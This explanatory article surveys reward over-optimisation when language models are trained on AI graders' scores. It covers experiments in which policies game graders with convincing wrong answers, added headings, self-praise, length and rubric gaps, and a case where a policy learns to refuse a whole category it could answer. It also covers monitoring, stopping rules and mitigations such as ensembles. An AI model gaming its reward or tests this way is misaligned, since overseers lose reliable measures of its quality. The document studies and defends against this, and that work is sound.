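*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that a second grader catches only some of the first grader's errors. In its experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model graded its own GSM8K answers and then trained on its preferences. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Models that had played no part in the training also accepted more of its wrong answers afterwards, with the rate rising from 48% to 57% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Even a rule requiring graders from three model families to agree let through 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

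Haosen Wang found weaker transfer. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen grader hardly fooled a Llama model, while those that had fooled the larger Qwen graders partly fooled it.

### Which pairings fail most

Graders start with different false-positive rates, so a fair comparison has to allow for how much room each has to get worse. Haosen Wang used the fraction

$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}_t-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

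where $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the false-positive rate before training and $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ is the rate at step $t$. A grader that goes from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47% has used up 31 of the 84 points available, so $h$ is about 0.37.

Graders that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to end with a lower $h$. The rank correlation between AUC and $h$ was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the larger grader also had a lower $h$. But AUC is only a rough guide. With the smaller policy, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama graders had almost the same AUC, but $h$ reached 0.82 for the Qwen grader and 0.67 for the Llama grader.

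Two comparisons planned in advance count against the competing explanation that the gap in ability between grader and policy matters most. If that explanation were right, a very small policy would be fairly safe to train. In one comparison, training reached $h=0.3$ after about 17 steps with a grader six times the size of its policy, but took about 45 steps with a more accurate grader only five times the size of its policy. However, 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the two explanations.

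The policy's own accuracy also limits the damage. If a share $a$ of its answers is correct, and the grader accepts a share $t$ of the correct answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, the pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$\big(a\,t+(1-a)\,f\big)-a\;=\;(1-a)\,f-a\,(1-t)\;\le\;1-a$$

The gap can never be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. In Zhou's experiment, accuracy was about 21% before training, and the gap reached 0.74 out of a possible 0.79. Accuracy was low partly because the required answer format suppressed reasoning. When the same model reasoned before answering, it was right about 84% of the time on a related test, and the gap was only 0.09. Small policies tend to make more mistakes, so a flawed grader can reward more wrong answers. This is an inference from the formula, and a small policy on an easy task would be an exception.

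The GSM8K evidence covers one type of task and graders that answered without first writing out their reasoning. Haosen Wang ran each pairing only two to four times, and the control with true labels only twice per policy. The results show that a prompted grader can ruin a short training run, but not how often a large reasoning grader would fail on open-ended writing.

### Isolated errors and errors about a whole category

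In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured how scattered grading errors and consistent ones affect policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The policies answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

One artificial grader accepted a fixed, arbitrarily chosen 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised which wrong answers earned reward. On new questions the grader accepted 35 to 36%, no more than chance, so the policy had not learned to exploit the grader's errors there.

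A grader's errors on a few questions in a category can spread to the rest of the category. The prompted graders needed strict cut-offs, because with lenient ones the policies learned to answer everything. At the strictest setting, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen grader accepted only answers it rated at least 98% likely to be right. Among the 750 training questions, the Llama policy correctly answered 12 about capitals of former states, but the grader rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy got 94% of the refused capitals right.

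They also tested whether those 12 verdicts were the cause by changing only those 12 in a fixed set of verdicts that was about as lenient as the true answers. Refusals in the category rose from 5% when all 12 answers were accepted to 90% when all were rejected. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal this, since the policy refused less often elsewhere. A majority vote of five graders removed nearly as much of the category, because the graders were uncertain about the same answers.

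The policy also turned the grader's tendency into a rule about which type of question to refuse. An OLMo grader rejected 84% of correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama policy trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. The answers were short and factual, and Yue and Vance leave open whether the same happens in longer writing.

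### Rubrics: criteria applied wrongly and criteria left out

Some developers give the grader a checklist for each prompt, often called a rubric, and use the weighted share of criteria met as the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions. They used either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the grader and kept the other training settings the same.

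The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria the training grader had just started to credit that all three panel members rejected. This measure focuses on what the policy has just learned, and requiring unanimity makes the estimate conservative.

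| | GPT-4o-mini as grader | gpt-oss-120b as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical policy: start, best, last | 21.4, 29.3, 27.7 | 21.4, 31.9, 31.6 |

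With the weaker grader, most of the late gains in reward came from credit that the panel considered undeserved. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, still rose until step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the stronger grader, the score rose for longer and stayed near its peak. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in undeserved credit under GPT-4o-mini, so the problem wasn't limited to the small policy.

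The graders often credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required fact. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as gpt-oss-120b, but the two models made these three kinds of error in similar proportions.

The panel is an imperfect reference. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, its members scored 79 to 81 on a measure of agreement with the experts, where 100 is perfect. The stronger training grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. Some of the 15 to 28% that the panel rejected when gpt-oss-120b was the training grader may be the panel's mistakes. The small difference between the two training graders also shows that comparing graders with experts on a fixed set of answers can reveal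 little about a training run. However, each configuration ran only once.

Applying a rubric correctly doesn't help when the rubric omits something important. A panel of models compared a policy's answers before and after it was trained on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b. When they used the rubrics, panel members preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same models preferred the starting model's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long, and the panel rated them more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

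This reversal is strong evidence that the panel's broader judgement differs from the rubrics, but weaker evidence that the policy got worse. The instructions for judging without a rubric were to prefer a shorter, accurate answer to a long one with several errors, which would count against the trained policy. The same run improved on HealthBench, though HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward answers for what they include. No human readers compared the two sets of answers.

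### Biases added on purpose

Researchers can measure a grader's error exactly if they add the error themselves, whereas a panel can only estimate it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the sum of two scores. A 27-billion-parameter model graded each answer against a rubric, and the same model, with a different prompt, added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The rubric score was the reference, although it may have its own biases.

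The researchers counted exploitation as starting at the step where the two rewards had clearly separated and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. The table also gives each policy's later score on a test from the same field.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction-following: start of exploitation | Test score | Medical questions: start of exploitation | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
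| Untrained policy | – | 31.7 | – | 42.8 |
| No bonus | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| A fixed structure | Step 301 | 27.3 | None seen | – |
| Blessings and similar phrases | None seen | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, and in all six it scored lower than the policy trained without a bonus. Self-praise did the most damage but took the longest to appear, and a run of 400 steps would have been too short to show it.

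A grader that overrates every answer equally doesn't cause this harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts the grader's curve by a constant, so it can't make the reference score fall while the proxy score rises. These bonuses were harmful because only some answers received them, and the policy could learn to produce those answers.

The policy tended to discover a feature sooner if it already appeared in good answers early in training, because the legitimate reward for those answers made the feature more common. A grader can't reward a feature until the policy produces it, which may explain why two settings had no exploitation. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often the starting policy produced each flaw by how often the grader accepted it. The result correctly predicted which flaw was exploited first in all 12 main runs where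 exploitation occurred.

### What a reward model would take from such grades

None of these experiments trained a reward model on the faulty grades, so how those grades would affect the full method is partly inference. Suppose the grader accepts 16 of every 100 wrong answers, as the best GSM8K grader did before training, and a reward model matches 90% of its grades, with the disagreements spread at random. The reward model would accept about 14 of those 16 answers and about 8 of the 84 that the grader rejected, for a total of 22 or 23 wrong answers instead of 16.

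Comparing the reward model with its grader would reveal only the 8 errors that the reward model added. A reward model that copied the grader more exactly would reproduce closer to all 16 of the grader's own errors.

Real reward models can do worse than this calculation suggests, because their errors also follow patterns. For example, GPT-4o already tended to overrate elaborate wrong answers, and the reward model that Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained on its plain labels overrated them much more.

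A reward model may also average out isolated grading mistakes that a policy rewarded directly by the grader would memorise. If the grader doubts a whole category, the reward model would probably learn that doubt, because it can recognise the category as easily as the policy did. It might even turn the doubt into a rule, though nobody has yet tested this with the former-state capitals.

It is therefore better to spend more of the budget on the quality of the original grades than on their number. Mahmoud and colleagues note that developers often choose weak graders partly because strong ones cost much more to run. This cost matters less when the grader labels only a fixed dataset.

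## Monitoring a run and deciding when to stop

Both kinds of error can grow while the training score rises smoothly. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training grader's score peaked at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it, even in runs where the reference panel's score had already begun to fall. A developer without ground truth therefore needs scores that are not used in training.

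### What to measure at each checkpoint

Before training starts, the developer sets aside a few hundred prompts that neither the policy nor the reward model will train on. At fixed intervals, perhaps every 20 to 50 steps, the current policy answers all of them. The reward model, the original grader and a stronger grader from another model family then score the answers. At a few checkpoints, people also compare a sample of the policy's answers with the starting model's, in random order and without knowing which is which.

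| Comparison | Error it exposes | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and original grader | Reward-model error | Grader errors that the reward model copied |
| Original grader and stronger grader | Grader errors that the stronger grader doesn't make | Errors that both graders make |
| Stronger grader and people | Errors common to AI graders | Errors that people can't spot in the time they have |

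With 200 prompts and 25 evaluations, each grader scores 5,000 answers, less than half a percent of the 1.2 million in one of Liu and colleagues' longest runs, so the developer can afford an expensive grader. In *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much per token, provided the reference score every 20 steps.

Each evaluation should also record the average answer length, the KL divergence and the share of answers that hit the length limit. Somebody should read the answers with the highest proxy scores, since Liu and colleagues found their policy's invented rules only by reading its answers.

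### What a gap between the scores means

Let $P_t$ be the average proxy score at checkpoint $t$, $R_t$ the average reference score and $Q_t$ the true quality. If each scorer is wrong by a fixed amount, then

$$P_t-R_t=(Q_t+b_P)-(Q_t+b_R)=b_P-b_R$$

which is the same at every checkpoint, so a fixed bias can't make one curve fall while the other rises.

A gap that widens while both scores rise is weaker evidence of over-optimisation. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If the share of good answers rises from 50% to 60%, its pass rate rises from 55% to 62%, which is seven points instead of ten. A more accurate grader's pass rate would rise more, so the gap between the two would change even if the policy had exploited neither. But if the policy learns to write bad answers that the first grader accepts 40% of the time, that grader's pass rate rises from 55% to 65%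 even though the share of good answers is still 50%. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) draws the same distinction for comparisons between two systems, and points out that adding more prompts doesn't remove this kind of distortion.

The clearest warning is a reference score that falls while the proxy score rises. In the *Rubric Dropout* baseline, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions reached its best reference score, 31.2%, near step 240. That score then declined, while the training grader's score on the same answers rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

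When the graders mark separate criteria, the developer can also calculate the overclaim fraction:

$$\text{overclaim}=\frac{\text{criteria that the proxy accepts and the reference rejects}}{\text{all criteria}}$$

The opposite disagreement is underclaim, and the gap in pass rates equals overclaim minus underclaim. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the criteria and Claude accepted 48.7%, a gap of 39 points. Overclaim was 41.5% and underclaim 2.5%, so nearly all the disagreements were over criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected. If two graders disagreed about many criteria but had equal pass rates, the gap would be zero, while the overclaim fraction would still show the disagreement.

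Neither measure reveals a bias that both scorers share. If both scorers add 0.3 points for every hundred words in an answer, and the answers grow by 200 words, both curves rise by 0.6 points and the gap between them stays the same.

Taking the second grader from another family helps with this less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on the same true and false claims. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

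$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. In one of their tests, which read verdicts from the models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. If both models accept 30% of false claims, that difference lowers the rate of shared errors from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts only 20% lowers it to 12.6%. The measured benefit of crossing families was smaller still, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. The second grader's accuracy therefore matters more than its family.

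Adding more graders also has limited value, so some human comparisons are hard to avoid. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

### Choosing between five checkpoints

In the invented run below, the reward model learned from numeric grades, so all the scores are on the same 0 to 10 scale. Each score is an average over the same 200 prompts.

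| Step | Reward model (proxy) | Original grader | Stronger grader (reference) | Proxy minus reference | Words per answer | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 180 | 0 |
| 200 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 195 | 6 |
| 400 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 215 | 14 |
| 600 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 270 | 27 |
| 800 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 390 | 48 |

The reward model and the original grader both give their highest scores at step 800, but the reference score, which comes from a stronger grader, is highest at step 600. Over the whole run, the gap between the reward model's score and the reference score grows by 1.7 points. Of that, 0.7 comes from a growing difference between the reward model and the original grader, and 1.0 from a growing difference between the original grader and the stronger one. A reward model that matched the original grader perfectly would therefore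 have prevented less than half of the increase.

The reference scores are less precise than they look. Because every checkpoint answers the same prompts, the developer can subtract one checkpoint's score from another's prompt by prompt. If those differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin of error on their average is

$$1.96\times\frac{2}{\sqrt{200}}\approx0.28$$

Step 600 is $0.1\pm0.28$ above step 400, which is no evidence of a difference. The fall of 0.3 from step 600 to step 800 only just exceeds the 0.28 margin. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 1,500 prompts.

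The checkpoint from step 400 is the best one to keep. Its reference score matches step 600's within the margin of error, its answers are a fifth shorter, and it has moved about half as far from the starting model. It is also the safer choice if the reference grader overrates length. Subtracting 0.3 points for every hundred words added to the answers since the start of training gives 6.3 for step 400, 6.2 for step 600 and 5.6 for step 800, the last barely above the starting model's score.

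Suppose people then compare step 400 with the starting model on the 200 prompts and prefer step 400 in 62% of cases. The 95% interval runs from about 55% to 69%, so people see an improvement, though its size is uncertain. If they had preferred step 400 in only 52% of cases, with an interval from 45% to 59%, the developer would have reason to doubt the reference grader's gain of 0.9 points. The highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, so any score the developer publishes should come from new prompts.

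### When to end the run

If the developer saves every checkpoint, continuing the run too long wastes computation but doesn't lose the best policy. The formulas for the theoretical peak don't help much here, because their coefficients come from a reference curve that the developer hasn't measured yet.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a run after its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. In a simulation of a shared computing cluster, this rule stopped 99% of the over-optimising runs and only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point ended 64.5% of the healthy runs, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of the over-optimising ones. Frequent evaluation saved more computation than it used. Checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking after every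 30% saved less than 1%.

In the simulation, the evaluation score was true quality plus noise, and healthy runs improved to the end. Real runs often level off, and then the rule fires by chance. If quality is flat and the noise is independent, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of being in descending order. Over ten evaluations, the chance of this happening at least once is about 77%. Stopping on a plateau loses little unless the policy would have improved later, but the rule firing is weak evidence that the policy has over-optimised. A sensible addition is to require that the reference score has fallen from its best value by more than the margin of error. The invented run has had one fall, just over the margin, so running one more evaluation before stopping would be reasonable.

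Some methods don't need a second grader. One is Mahmoud and colleagues' "self-internalization gap", which works when the reward comes from a rubric. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. Within each of their four runs, this measure correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. But it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out, and their rubrics left out a lot.

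Another method is to look for changes in the training logs. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores from six runs in which the policy had exploited a bias they had added. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what shortcut the policy was using and searched for the step where it became established. It found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the step differed from the reference by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. Since every run contained exploitation, this test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

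Stopping at the right time can also work better than a KL penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports this for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy, using a statistic designed to detect reward hacking to decide when to stop. GPT-4 judged the results.

### Headings that raised a grader's scores

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which a reference that required very few resources exposed a problem. Su was training four models with four mixtures of rewards. One mixture used no reward model, and its only reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to factual questions with the correct answers.

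Fifteen of the 16 runs looked normal. In the other, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained only on that reward changed abruptly around step 400. Within a few hundred steps, the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

Su then checked whether the answers contained the words of the correct answer. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the correct one, compared with 8.0% for the untrained model. Grading the same answers five times gave pass rates between 32% and 34%, so random grading error did not cause this gap. The post doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the training curve.

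The policy had learned to format its answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and made-up sections titled "Key context". To test whether the format was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to existing answers without changing their content, then graded them again. Su also repeated the reformatting with a newer OpenAI model.

| Answers | Pass rate before | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the newer model |
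|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Untrained model, training task | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Exploiting policy, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Exploiting policy, training task | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

The untrained model gained 7 to 15 points from formatting alone. The exploiting policy lost points in three of its four tests, presumably because its format already suited GPT-4o. Its ten-point gain in the fourth doesn't fit that explanation. A model that reformats an answer may also correct it, so anyone repeating the test should compare the final answers before and after reformatting.

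Su later switched to a five-line grading prompt and has not seen the problem since. This is only mildly encouraging, because the problem appeared in just one of the first 16 runs.

The reformatting test is especially useful for monitoring because it doesn't require correct answers. A developer can rewrite the starting model's outputs in the late policy's style and grade them again. If rewriting raises the scores about as much as training did, style probably accounts for most of the training gain.

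### False alarms

A bug can produce the same curves as over-optimisation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argued that ordinary training on human feedback can make models better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. In one of the paper's tasks, the policy received a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its proxy score rose during training, but its accuracy did not.

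Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined this result in an ICLR 2026 blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reproduced the curves but noticed that the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each story to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right.

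They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could process it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy score rose, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they left out part of the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the proxy score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the older model or its prompts must have contributed to the original decline.

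The re-examination covers one of the paper's settings and didn't repeat its human study. Wen, Zhong and colleagues responded that limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators also have limited information. That is a fair defence of training the reward model without the story, but a weaker defence of training the policy without it, because a developer would normally let the policy read the document it has to answer questions about.

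Before blaming the reward model or the grader, a developer should rule out the following bugs:

- Prompts or documents cut short, or missing from a scorer's input. Printing the exact text that each model received is the quickest check.
- Answers cut short. In the *Rubric Dropout* baseline on science questions, every late answer hit the length limit, which may account for some of the fall in its reference score.
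- Answers that the software can't read. Accuracy in the corrected story experiment dipped for the first 75 steps while the policy was learning the output format.
- A policy that always picks the same option. The starting checkpoint in the story task already answered B 88.5% of the time.
- The wrong starting checkpoint, or reversed labels. Evaluating the policy before its first update can reveal a wrong checkpoint, and reading a few labelled pairs can reveal reversed labels.
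- A change in the grader, since providers sometimes update hosted models. Grading a fixed set of old answers at every checkpoint reveals this, because their average score should stay the same.

If the scores still diverge after these checks, the developer should stop the run, keep the chosen checkpoint, and perhaps refresh the reward model before training further.

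## Measures that reduce over-optimisation, and how well they work

Stopping at the right checkpoint saves the best policy a run produced but doesn't improve it. Several other measures are meant to raise the policy's peak quality or slow the decline after it. Many of them reduce only reward-model error. Even if one removed that error completely, the policy could still exploit the grader, as Liu and colleagues' refusing policy did.

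### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models that learn from the same grades with different random seeds make somewhat different mistakes. An ensemble takes advantage of this by scoring each answer with several reward models and combining the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining $k$ scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

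$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{worst}}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{uncertainty}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

Worst-case scoring uses the lowest of the reward models' scores. Uncertainty-weighted scoring uses their mean minus their variance times a coefficient $\lambda$, so an answer loses reward when the models disagree about it.

Suppose four reward models score an answer that repeats "ensure" and "integrity" without naming a company. Three of them overrate those words and give the answer 2.4, 2.0 and 2.2, while the fourth gives it −0.6. The mean is 1.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.81, 0.25, 0.49 and 4.41, so the variance is 1.49. With $\lambda=0.5$, the uncertainty-weighted score is $1.5-0.745$, or about 0.76. The table compares this answer with two others.

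| Answer | Four scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a company and its donations | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| Repeats "ensure" and "integrity" | 2.4, 2.0, 2.2, −0.6 | 1.50 | −0.6 | 0.76 |
| Long bulleted list, no company | 2.4, 2.3, 2.5, 2.4 | 2.40 | 2.3 | 2.40 |

The mean ranks the "ensure" answer above the good one, and both cautious rules correct this. No rule helps with the bulleted list, because all four models overrate it.

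The models' scores also need a common zero point, which training on preferences doesn't provide. If one model scored every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others, worst-case scoring would always use that model's score for that prompt and ignore the rest. A small term in the training loss fixes this by pulling the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the labels and the reference score. Each ensemble had five reward models. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final reference score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, the gain was up to about 75%. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation even at n = 12,500, but the plain mean over-optimised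 with the noisy labels.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it. Preventing over-optimisation with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and trained five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in reward-model training.

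In a summarisation task using best-of-n with the largest reward models, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models that shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of separately pretrained models raised it to 90%. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

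Reinforcement learning exposed errors that all the ensemble members shared. About 8% of the answers in the assistant training data were lists, and the share was the same for preferred and rejected answers, but about half of the trained policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members all extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy's outputs are far from the training data.

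They judged outputs mainly with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, but found more reward hacking when they used a prompted model that had never seen those preferences. Coste and colleagues judged outputs with the same model that had produced their labels, which may be one reason their results look better.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for the cost of shared errors. If $J$ members have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between those errors is $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as this number of independent members would:

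$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the members' scores alone, so an outside reference is still needed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) contains a related proof that training with an ensemble that has a shared bias leads to the policy that the bias favours.

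Every reward model in an ensemble is trained on the same AI grades, so they all share the grader's bias. Ensembles therefore address only the reward-model errors that differ between members.

Choosing $\lambda$ is another difficulty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

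$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\ln\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

A large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes uncertainty-weighted scoring with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the KL coefficient, so the developer has no extra parameter to tune.

For the "ensure" answer, a KL coefficient of 0.1 gives $\lambda=5$ and an uncertainty-weighted score of about −6, although no member scored it below −0.6. The exact formula gives −0.46. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments, still recommend the uncertainty-weighted approximation for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. But they estimate that the variance from five members has a typical error of about 71%, so multiplying it by 5 seems unwise, and a small $\lambda$ chosen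 by testing looks safer.

In a more recent comparison, ensembles made only a small difference to accuracy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models built on two 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. An ensemble raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points. On RewardBench, the change ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.1. Accuracy is a poor guide to what happens in a long training run, so these results don't rule out a larger benefit during training.

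Coste and colleagues argued that several small reward models are easier to obtain than one large one, which someone would have to pretrain. That argument is weaker now that developers can download open-weight models in many sizes. Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one of the same size, and that computation might be better used on a single larger model. Their results suggest that using an ensemble and using a larger reward model can each add some benefit, since ensembles still helped when the reward model was about as large as the policy.

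### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model estimates its own uncertainty without several full copies of the network. A common version keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer, so one pass through the model gives both an average score and a variance. The developer can subtract the variance from the average score, as with an ensemble. Also like an ensemble, the model can give a wrong score with low variance to outputs far from its training data.

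Duan and colleagues' Bayesian non-negative reward model tries to change what the reward model learns. It calculates the score as

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge0,\ \Phi_k\ge0$$

where $\theta_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ in this answer and $\Phi_k$ is the weight of that feature across all answers. Both are uncertain quantities, and the training objective pulls most of them towards zero. An ordinary reward model can give a little credit for thousands of weak clues. This one has to explain the labels with fewer features, and the hope is that accidental clues such as length lose their weight.

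The measure reduced length bias. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answers are longer and more elaborate, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. With 40,000 training comparisons, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 68.8% to 74.2% for the older Gemma model and from 74.5% to 77.2% for the newer one.

The evidence that it trains better policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version to train two Llama policies of the same size, then tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points, but averaging their individual benchmark results gives gains of only about 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the 7.5 comes from two benchmarks, including a 39-point rise on trivia questions. Training on preferences is unlikely to teach a model that many facts, so the policy probably changed how it presents its answers.

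Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers each. They preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and the starting model in 31%, and rated the other 18% as ties. This suggests some improvement, but the comparison doesn't include a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

The method addresses reward-model error. A preference for long answers that comes from the grader would probably survive it.

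### Fresh labels on current outputs

Reward models err mainly because the policy's outputs drift away from those the reward model learned from, and collecting new labels deals with this more directly. Christiano and colleagues recommended it in 2017, and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured how many labels it takes with current models.

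In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert, writing feedback on each story and then scoring it. A second copy of Qwen3-8B served as the reward model. To find out how much improvement was possible, the researchers first trained a policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded stories and raised the score by 39 points on a 100-point scale. They then calculated what share of that gain each cheaper method achieved.

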